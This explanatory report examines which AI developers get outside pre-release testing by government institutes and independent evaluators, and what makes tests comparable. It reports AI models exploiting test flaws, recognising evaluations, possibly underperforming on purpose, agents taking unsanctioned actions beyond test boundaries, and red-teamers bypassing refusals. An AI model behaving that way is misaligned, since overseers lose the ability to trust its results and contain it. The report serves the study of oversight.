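# Unequal access to government and independent testers of AI models

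## Outside testing of AI models before release

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. Since 2023, a few outside organizations have also tested these models, sometimes before the public could use them. The two best known belong to the American and British governments, and the others are non-profits and private firms. Nearly all of this outside testing is done under voluntary arrangements, mostly with a few very large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Whether this puts other developers at a disadvantage depends on what the tests involve, who runs them and what the testers may do with the results.

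### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of a safety-relevant property of a model. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists four areas for the government's new testing institute to cover: abilities that a criminal or terrorist could misuse, harms to society such as manipulation and bias, the strength of a system's safeguards, and abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators. A dangerous capability evaluation measures what a model can do when somebody deliberately directs it towards harm.

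Hacking is a useful example because the tests are simple to score. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the AI Security Institute described two kinds of test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One was capture-the-flag, an exercise also used in human security contests. Testers hide a "flag" in a computer system that has a weakness, and the model must find and exploit the weakness to retrieve the flag. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, and the testers average the results over repeated runs. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

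The other test was a simulated company network that the institute named The Last Ones. Taking full control of the network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and the institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

These numbers could overstate or understate the model's abilities. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. But each attempt ended after 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at that limit. The model failed a second simulation, meant to test attacks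 on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the testers learned little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

In tests of safeguards, the testers play the attacker and try to talk a model into giving help that it should refuse. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star, describes one such "red team" at the British institute. The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. It tells the company about the problems it finds, and the company tries to fix them and reports back.

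A developer can run all of these tests itself, and the large ones do, but nobody else can check the results. The developer also has a product to sell, and it chooses the tests and how hard to probe the model. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology complained that the top companies ran most evaluations of the most advanced systems internally, that outsiders could not verify them, and that developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality.

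Outside tests are not necessarily better than a developer's own, because the developer's staff know the model and may draw more out of it than visitors can in a short stay. The department itself listed evaluators' underestimation of a system's abilities as a research problem. But outsiders are less involved in the commercial decision, and governments also have secret knowledge that the department considered indispensable for tests that touch on national security.

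### The testers and their powers

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The Biden administration established it as the AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave it a narrower list of risks, headed by cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also gave the center new work, including assessing adversaries' AI systems and resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. In a Harvard commentary, Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name as a sign that innovation, speed and competitiveness had displaced long-term risk and public accountability.

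By November 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost identical to the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI". But according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the report feared political interference with the centre's findings, while others thought closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a centre of this kind by law.

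Britain's institute opened in November 2023, also as the AI Safety Institute, and was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to its own page. Its founding document stated that it was not a regulator, would not certify any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. It tests models to inform governments about the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The second aim gives companies a practical reason to take part.

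A company may also stop taking part. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel anyone to hand over a model and relies on goodwill. It appeared after an autumn in which companies had cooperated less reliably. First, Anthropic reportedly kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI before the launch on 1 September, while giving access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Then the White House asked the leading companies to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

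*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a legal right to see models and of any power to halt their deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had already called in July for a regulator with both powers, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Ministers have defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law.

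Governments can block a model using powers separate from the testing agreements. In June 2026, for example, the United States imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect shut out foreign users.

METR has the longest record of the independent evaluators. It is an American non-profit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, and examines whether their developers could lose control of them. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

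Apollo Research specialises in testing models for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter, and announced a separate team to build monitoring products (Apollo Research, 2026). Commercial work can pay for research, though it may make the evaluator less willing to offend a customer. SecureBio, a non-profit, examines whether models could help someone cause a biological catastrophe.

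A developer can hire a private testing firm without waiting for a government to take an interest, but the developer is then paying its own examiner. The tester's skill matters as much as its independence. Misconfigurations at one testing firm, Irregular, led to security incidents in 2026 involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ITPro. Government testers have had similar trouble. In July 2026, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents over 122 runs of its cyber tests but found no real-world harm, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

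No tester in any of these voluntary arrangements, public or private, can stop a release. METR argued in its early days that where a model carries a significant risk of global catastrophe, the decision to release it "can’t lie only with the company that creates it". In practice, the company still makes that decision. A tester can warn the company, inform a government if the terms allow it, and publish. Timing also limits what testers can find. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught that summer's break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

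### How the arrangements began

In March 2023, METR was still ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and was testing OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in partnership with the two companies. It tested whether an agent built on such a model could acquire resources, copy itself to other computers and adapt to obstacles. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) described the method in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* and hoped it would inform decisions about security and monitoring. ARC Evals called the work a pilot for the evaluations that safe development would later need.

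Little followed the pilot for more than a year. METR's website lists no model evaluations between March 2023 and August 2024. In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The press reported afterwards that the leading companies had agreed to let governments test models before release, but the published record of the session on testing contained no specific promise from any of them. Computer Weekly noted that by the spring of 2024 a House of Commons committee was worried by reports that the British institute could not get access to some models. The institute's first published test results, from April 2024, covered models that were already public.

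Only one recent case was publicly known at that time of a developer sharing a model before release with an evaluator of dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind had given the British institute limited access. Developers more often invited individual experts to probe a model for perhaps ten hours each. This can reveal surprising failures, but it involves much less work than a standard set of tests that specialists have spent thousands of hours building.

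The first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, came on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the US institute would receive each company's major new models before and after release and would suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* were not legally binding. The Trump administration later renegotiated both and in May 2026 added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

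Independent evaluators also became busier. METR lists work with OpenAI or Anthropic every few months from August 2024 until the end of 2025. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 before its public release and reports that it ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. Outside testing had been an occasional favour in 2023, but it was becoming routine for the companies that already took part.

### Smaller developers, and what they may be missing

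The five companies with American agreements are all either very large or among the best-funded AI developers in the world. "Smaller developer" covers every other company that trains or substantially modifies general-purpose models, which is a varied group.

A well-funded newcomer with a model close to the best is in much the same position as the large developers. Its model may carry the same risks, and it could in principle sign the same agreement. But it may not have worked with the institutes yet, and it may have fewer staff to spare for hosting a tester.

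An open-weight developer publishes its model's trained parameters for anyone to download, so testers do not need its permission. METR evaluated DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models in early 2025 without the company's involvement, and the US centre has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. But open-weight developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so they cannot fix every copy if testers find a serious problem after release.

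Many more companies fine-tune someone else's model, which means training it further for their own purpose, such as legal or medical work. An outside tester may have examined the original model, but further training can weaken safeguards or add abilities, so the earlier result may no longer hold.

A foreign developer may face a political obstacle. The American centre has orders to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, so a Chinese company can expect its examination to resemble an inspection by a rival. A company from a friendly country avoids that suspicion but still has to interest another government's institute in testing its models. Some developers, such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, are both foreign and open-weight.

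There are two arguments that unequal testing harms such companies. The first is about credibility. A bank or ministry choosing between two similar models may trust the one that government scientists have examined. If only large developers can get that examination, their rivals cannot earn the same trust, however safe their models are. The second is about compliance. Where the law requires developers to assess a model's dangers or bring in an outside assessor, a company that already works with a recognised tester may have results ready, staff who know the procedure and a fair idea of what will satisfy the authorities. A newcomer would have to pay for all of this.

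Either claim could hold without the other, and both depend on whether a comparable test is available elsewhere, meaning one that supports the same conclusion about the same risk with similar confidence, whoever performs it. If a private firm could put a small company's model through an attack simulation as demanding as The Last Ones, and customers and regulators believed the result, the company would have little need of a government agreement. So it matters a great deal whether a smaller developer can get such a test, from whom, and at what price.

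## Which developers are tested, and by whom

OpenAI and Anthropic have by far the longest public records of outside testing by the American centre, the British institute and METR. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have shorter ones. Meta did not join the American agreements, at least until the summer, but gave private testers access to its models.

There is much less evidence about testing beyond the leading developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for stricter audits of the leading companies, described the situation in January as "voluntary participation by few developers". That description is based partly on its authors' own experience, because so little information about outside testing is public.

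### The public record

The table below covers seven large American companies and seven other developers. "Agreement" means a publicly reported testing agreement. "With help" means the company gave the tester access, before or after release. "Without help" means the tester used an already public model without involving the company. "None listed" means METR's list of evaluation reports has no entry for that developer. A dash means unknown, so a test may have taken place.

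| Developer | American centre | British institute | METR | Apollo Research and private firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agreement, 2024 | With help | With help, repeatedly | Apollo, Irregular |
| Anthropic | Agreement, 2024 | With help, though it reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 | With help, repeatedly | Irregular |
| Google DeepMind | Agreement, 2026 | With help (limited access by spring 2024) | With help, 2026 pilot | – |
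| Microsoft | Agreement, 2026 | Agreement, by one report | None listed | – |
| xAI | Agreement, 2026 | – | Gave access, but no report listed | – |
| Meta | No agreement by June 2026, unclear since | – | With help, 2026 pilot | Apollo, Irregular |
| Amazon | Not among the five known signatories | – | None listed | – |
| DeepSeek (China) | Without help | – | Without help, three reports | – |
| Alibaba, maker of Qwen (China) | – | – | Without help, one report | – |
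| Z.ai (China) | Without help | – | None listed | – |
| Moonshot (China) | – | – | None listed | – |
| Mistral (France) | Not among the five known signatories | – | None listed | – |
| Cohere (Canada) | Not among the five known signatories | – | None listed | – |
| Reflection (United States) | Not among the five known signatories | – | None listed | – |

The METR column is the most complete, because METR keeps a public list of its evaluation reports and marks which ones involved the developer. Of the 15 reports listed, 12 are partnerships, all with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three cover Chinese models, whose developers took no part. But a partnership does not always mean a test before release. METR's report on GPT-4o came out in August 2024, about three months after OpenAI released the model.

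METR's list also leaves out work that produced no public report. For example, xAI has given METR access and free use of its models, but the list includes no report on an xAI model. So "none listed" probably means that the public has no METR report on a company's models to consult, but it is only weak evidence that METR never looked at them.

Google and Meta are in the METR column because of a different kind of exercise. From mid-February to mid-March 2026, METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that a group of agents could plausibly begin running on a small scale without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down. METR was assessing the companies and did not tie the exercise to any product release.

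In that pilot, METR let any company drop out silently until the company approved the use of its non-public information. The four companies named are those that stayed to the end, and outsiders cannot tell whether any others dropped out. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities, so readers cannot use the report to rank them. A second exercise ran from August to October.

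The last column is certainly incomplete. Apollo Research reports that it ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025, but it doesn't name them. Naming them would fill several of the empty cells. Meta has published the results of one Apollo test, although they were unflattering. According to its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Muse Spark had the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" Apollo had yet observed, meaning that the model often recognised that it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model knows it is being tested.

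The evidence for Microsoft's agreement with the British institute is thin. It comes from a trade website, Knowledge Hub Media, whose article *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* summarizes the American announcement.

Other assessments of the industry put the same two companies ahead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, credited OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. Anthropic's commitments are to future audits, which count for less than completed ones.

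### The May agreements and the pressure on Meta

The American centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements allow it to evaluate models before and after public release and to carry out related research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

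The forty evaluations probably reflect repeated work with a few developers more than wide coverage of the industry, since only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly announced agreements before that day. NIST did not list the evaluations, and one model may go through several, so the number of models tested could be forty or far fewer.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Three weeks later the New York Times reported that the administration had been pressing Meta by email to submit its models. Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to a review, according to a summary of the report in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta did not publicly confirm what the emails contained.

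Amazon had not signed an agreement either, as far as public announcements show. The claim that Meta was alone could be true only if it excludes Amazon from the "major" developers or if Amazon had signed an unannounced agreement.

The agreement seemed close to being signed on 24 June, when Hale (2026) published a report headlined *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 two weeks later. The contents page of Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) has two headings for third-party red teaming and none for a government test, though such a test could have taken place without getting its own heading.

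It is unclear whether Meta has signed since. In August, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia were among the companies taking part in a new White House framework for reviewing models, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, but this is different from signing a testing agreement with the centre. The framework reportedly covers only "closed" models, whose developers do not publish the weights (TechCentral.ie, *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release*, 2026), so a company that publishes its weights could take part in the discussions and still have nothing to submit.

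Meta could fall into either group. In October it announced a model called Muse Wonder, which it said matched ChatGPT and Claude, but it did not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

### What system cards reveal about outside testers

Developers' own publications offer another way to measure coverage. When a large developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests and safeguards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), identified who carried out each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and who funded those evaluators.

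Developers carried out 68% of these evaluations themselves. Outsiders carried out the other 166 or so, a little over two per system card. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly in different developers' cards, and some had received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

The study also found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders appeared repeatedly. Funding was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance. If one of the main funders withdrew, several developers could lose an outside tester at the same time.

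The 68% figure is the share of evaluations that developers ran themselves, and it is a poor measure of how much the outside ones contributed. A quick run of a standard benchmark and a month of expert probing each count as one evaluation. A developer that runs dozens of routine tests and hires one very good outside tester would have a high share of internal evaluations. An open-weight model's card might list no outside tests even though several organisations examined the model after release.

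The study notes that it could map only what evaluators and funders disclose. Its sample also consists entirely of developers that publish system cards for advanced models, so it omits any small company that publishes nothing, whether or not anyone has tested its model. System cards also don't normally cover models that were never released to the public, some of which the American centre has tested. The mapping is therefore good evidence that a small group of testers serves the developers who publish cards, but it cannot show how many other developers looked for a tester and failed to find one.

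### Tests that need no agreement

The American centre also tests some open-weight models whose developers have no agreement with it. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and found that they performed worse and were less secure than the American models it compared them with. It later assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

METR published reports on DeepSeek's V3 and R1, then one on DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025. Its list of reports includes no evaluations of models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Meta or Amazon.

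Some developers outside the agreements are tested by the same organisations that test OpenAI and Anthropic, but they get little of the practical benefit. Testing begins after release, so the developer cannot fix weaknesses beforehand. It does not choose the timing or explain to the testers how to get the best results from its system, and it may learn of the findings only when its customers do. For DeepSeek, a published American evaluation that ranks it below its American competitors is more likely to reduce trust in the company than to increase it.

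Publishing a model's weights also does not guarantee that it will be tested, because testers choose which public models to evaluate. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, publishes its weights too, but METR lists no evaluation report on its models.

### The request to test in America first

An agreement with one government can delay testing by another. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. It cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security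 Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) also quotes an official's blunter reason, "Because they're American companies".

Anthropic had already kept one model from the British institute that month. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that only the US government would review the most advanced systems. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the case that followed the White House request as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But because that request came from the company's own government, the second case is weaker evidence of how willing Anthropic was to be tested. METR had published a report on Claude Opus 5.5, made in partnership with Anthropic, two days before Politico's story.

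On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give the British institute early access without defying it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the companies had commented on the request or the reversal when Reuters summarised the two stories, so the public account of both depends on the newspapers' sources.

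The reversal allowed companies to share their models but did not require them to. The British institute has some of the most experienced testers in the world, but for 17 days it could not be sure of getting access to new models from the two companies it knew best. The request did not cover Mistral or Cohere, which could still offer the institute a model.

### What separates the tiers

Critics sometimes call unequal testing a "two-tier" system. The term fits if recognised testers regularly examine some developers' new models before release, with those developers' help, while other developers whose models pose similar risks cannot get the same testing even if they ask. Unequal coverage alone is not enough, since testers with limited staff have to leave some developers out. The table supports the first part of this definition, that some developers regularly get such testing. The second part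 is harder to establish and depends on why the other developers don't get it.

A developer's size does not fully explain whether it has a testing agreement. None of the smaller developers in the table has a known agreement with any tester, but Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, was outside the American agreements in June, and Amazon apparently was too.

A company has not always needed to be large to have its models tested. METR's predecessor tested Claude in early 2023, when Anthropic was a two-year-old start-up just releasing its first chatbot. This is the clearest case of a small developer getting access to testers, but it was not a typical one. Anthropic was building one of the most capable models of the time, and testing agents for dangerous abilities was so new that the evaluators called their work a pilot. A start-up of the same size today would probably be much further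 behind the leading developers and would be competing with them for testers' attention.

That suggests capability matters more than size. DeepSeek supports this, since testers examined its models without an invitation once they were strong enough to be interesting. But capability does not explain who has an agreement. Before adding safeguards, Meta put Muse Spark 1.1 at its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats, and could not rule out the same for cyberattacks. On ProtocolQA, a test of knowledge about laboratory procedures, the model scored 88.0, against 78.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 88.9 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was weaker at hacking, scoring 59.0 on the CyberGym benchmark, against 81.8 for GPT-5.5 and 78.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A government worried about biological weapons had as much reason to examine Meta's model as its competitors' models.

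Some signatories may also have less capable models than Meta. Meta compared Muse Spark 1.1 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not with any from Microsoft or xAI. This is only Meta's view of its peers, but it fits the idea that an agreement reflects more than the strength of a model.

Nationality separates the developers more clearly. Every company known to have signed with the American centre is American or American-owned, and the Chinese companies have had only uninvited tests. The September request shows that a government can treat a model's nationality as a reason to test it first. Still, being American is not enough, as Reflection and Amazon show. There is less evidence about developers from friendly countries. Mistral and Cohere are foreign, but they are also much smaller than the five signatories, so either nationality or size could explain their absence. No French or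 Canadian company has a model as strong as the best American ones, so there is no case that would settle the question.

An open-weight developer cannot prevent tests after release, which makes it easier for governments and testers to wait until then. Under the August framework, it may not have to submit to a test beforehand. It could still give a tester early access in the weeks before release, as the developer of a closed model could, and it would have a good reason to, because it cannot take the model back once the weights are published.

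Meta's case is best explained by its willingness to take part, which varied by tester. The company let METR examine its internal agents and published Apollo's findings on Muse Spark while it was still outside the American agreements. Anthropic was reportedly just as selective about who could test Mythos 5.1. A developer that can choose among testers is in a very different position from one that no tester has approached, even if both have the same empty cell in the table.

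It is much harder to judge whether smaller developers are willing to be tested. Several have at least shown an interest in managing severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that have published policies for keeping the risks of advanced models at an acceptable level, including Cohere, the American coding start-up Magic, the South Korean internet company Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Publishing a policy demands less of a company than an outside test, and it does not show that the company has asked for one. The best evidence that small developers are being refused access would be a case in which one with a risky model applied to a recognised tester and was turned away. Neither side has much reason to publicise such a refusal, because it would reveal that nobody had checked the developer's model and that the tester had left a possible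 danger unexamined.

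## What makes two outside tests comparable

A smaller developer that wants a substitute for a government test needs a comparable one. Two tests are comparable if they support the same conclusion with similar confidence, even if they are not identical. If one tester spends a month with a version of the model that has no safeguards and another spends a weekend with the public version, their results are not comparable, even if both ask the same questions.

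### Deciding what the test should show

According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), testers usually want to show one of three things: that a model can perform a task, that its safeguards can withstand an attack, or that it performs better than another model under equal conditions. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers should draw out the best performance a capable user could get from it. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, even if this suits one model better.

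Test results depend heavily on the "harness", the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of its progress and retry failed steps. In OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 performed better with a harness that condensed the record of its earlier work as the task grew longer. Testers with a simpler harness would have underestimated the model, no matter how many times they ran the exercise.

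Holding test conditions constant can also hide what a model can do. For one set of hacking tasks, the British institute, AISI, gives every model the same budget of 2.5 million tokens. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reported that this limit keeps results comparable across models but lowers success rates. The results are therefore much more useful for tracking progress over time than for finding out what a determined attacker could achieve.

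The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers always to score answers in the same way, but to prompt each model differently if they want to know the most it can do. A private tester therefore does not have to copy a government institute's prompts to produce a comparable result.

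AISI expects the guidance to make evaluations more comparable. But the guidance covers only automatically graded tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, so testers must look elsewhere for common methods in some of the areas that worry governments most.

### What the tester gets to work with

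Developers usually have several versions of a model. The public version refuses many dangerous requests and often runs behind filters that block harmful questions or answers. A "helpful-only" version has not been trained to refuse. Testers need the public version to judge the safeguards and the helpful-only version to judge what the model can do without them.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides a tester's access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. A tester with "black-box" access to the model sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes with the reasoning the model wrote first. "Grey-box" access adds the ability to train the model further and a partial view of its internal calculations, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token. "White-box" access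 lets the tester inspect and alter all of the model's internal calculations.

More access to a model can save a tester time or change the conclusion. Token probabilities let a tester estimate how often a model would give a certain answer with fewer runs. Further training can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Reasoning traces, the model's written working, can show why it answered as it did. For example, Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 in scenarios implying that high scores might cause its developer to remove an ability or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggested that it was not underperforming on purpose. But according to OpenAI, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples, so a tester who saw only the answers would have been too easily reassured.

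Developers can also tell testers which dangerous topics they left out of the training data, which safeguards they use and what their own tests found. Even a brief statement can help. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, though METR could not check this.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most tests. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun ones that went wrong, so they often find only the obvious problems.

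Computing power matters as much as time. For *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI ran seven models through simulated attacks with different token budgets. Each doubling of the budget brought a roughly similar gain, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the testing firm Irregular, also concluded that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do. A tester with little money could therefore judge a model harmless when a better-funded tester would find it dangerous.

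A careless tester can get a wrong answer even with good access. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes. Testers can also mislead themselves by adjusting their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists this among the most common and consequential mistakes in such work.

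Finally, a tester needs to be free to report bad news. METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and the company's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and wrote that it had changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

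Readers often cannot tell whether two tests took place under similar conditions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside testers on how much context they gave, on a scale of 0 to 2. On the tester's access and resources, 13 reports scored 0 and none scored above 1. Those reports date from 2023 to early 2025, and some newer ones describe access and resources better. For instance, METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists everything OpenAI provided.

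### What a run of failures can show

A model that fails a dangerous task every time a tester tries it might still succeed occasionally, and the number of attempts limits how high its true success rate could plausibly be. If that rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 failures the model could still have a success rate as high as about 10%, and after 300 failures about 1%.

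A model that rarely succeeds may still be useful to an attacker who can afford many attempts. At a 10% success rate, 30 attempts would produce at least one success 96% of the time. Even at 1%, 100 attempts would do so 63% of the time. OpenAI therefore recommends that testers consider reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate.

A rate limit restricts how many attempts a tester can make in a given time. Suppose each attempt at an attack simulation uses 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview. If the developer's endpoint (the connection through which testers send requests) allows 50 million tokens an hour, each attempt takes two hours. The table shows how many attempts fit into two days and into four weeks (about 20 business days), with the endpoint running around the clock, and what the tester could conclude if all of them failed.

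| Access to the endpoint | Attempts | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Two days, shared equally by four testers | 6 | 39% |
| Two days, one tester | 24 | 12% |
| Four weeks, shared equally by four testers | 84 | 3.5% |
| Four weeks, one tester | 336 | 0.9% |

(The percentages come from the exact formula. The 3/n shortcut is too high when n is very small, and would give 50% for six attempts.)

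A tester who can make only a few attempts could easily miss a serious ability. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester with time for only three attempts would have seen three failures about a third of the time.

The tester in a hurry could cut each attempt to 10 million tokens and fit 240 of them into two days. If all failed, the upper bound on the success rate would fall to a little over 1%, but only for attackers who give up that early. The tester would know very little about attackers who spend more, because AISI found that no model could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview itself would probably have failed all 240 times.

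Refusals cause a worse problem, because more attempts do not help at all. If a model refuses a request 300 times, the tester has good evidence that it will rarely help somebody who asks in that way, but almost none about whether it could help. An attacker who finds a way around the refusals might succeed on the first try. AISI's testers found a single method that got around GPT-5.5's refusals on all the malicious hacking requests that OpenAI had supplied. More attempts are also no help if the harness lacks a necessary tool or the model is underperforming on purpose. In each case, every attempt fails for the same reason, so the formula gives false confidence because it assumes that each attempt is an independent chance.

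### Why governments test models without safeguards

When NIST announced the May 2026 agreements, it explained that developers frequently give models with reduced or removed safeguards to the American centre so that it can thoroughly evaluate abilities relevant to national security. A model that refuses to explain how to attack a power grid may still be able to, and a government needs to know whether it can.

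Safeguards can also fail. Users find ways around them, and a thief who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's filters. Testing the version without safeguards shows how bad such a failure would be. The centre's agreements are also meant to give the government a clear picture of AI capabilities and international competition, and safeguards hardly matter for that purpose.

A test without safeguards overstates the danger of the public product, so a full assessment needs to test the model both with and without them. The developer also needs to be able to trust the tester. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests at two outside testers. A smaller developer that wants a comparable test from a private firm has to produce a version without safeguards and be confident that the firm can contain it. Even then, the firm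 may be unable to test in classified settings, which the American centre's agreements support.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Two proposals from January 2026 sort outside tests into levels. Charnock and colleagues sort them by what the tester receives, and *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts them by how confident the reader can be in the result.

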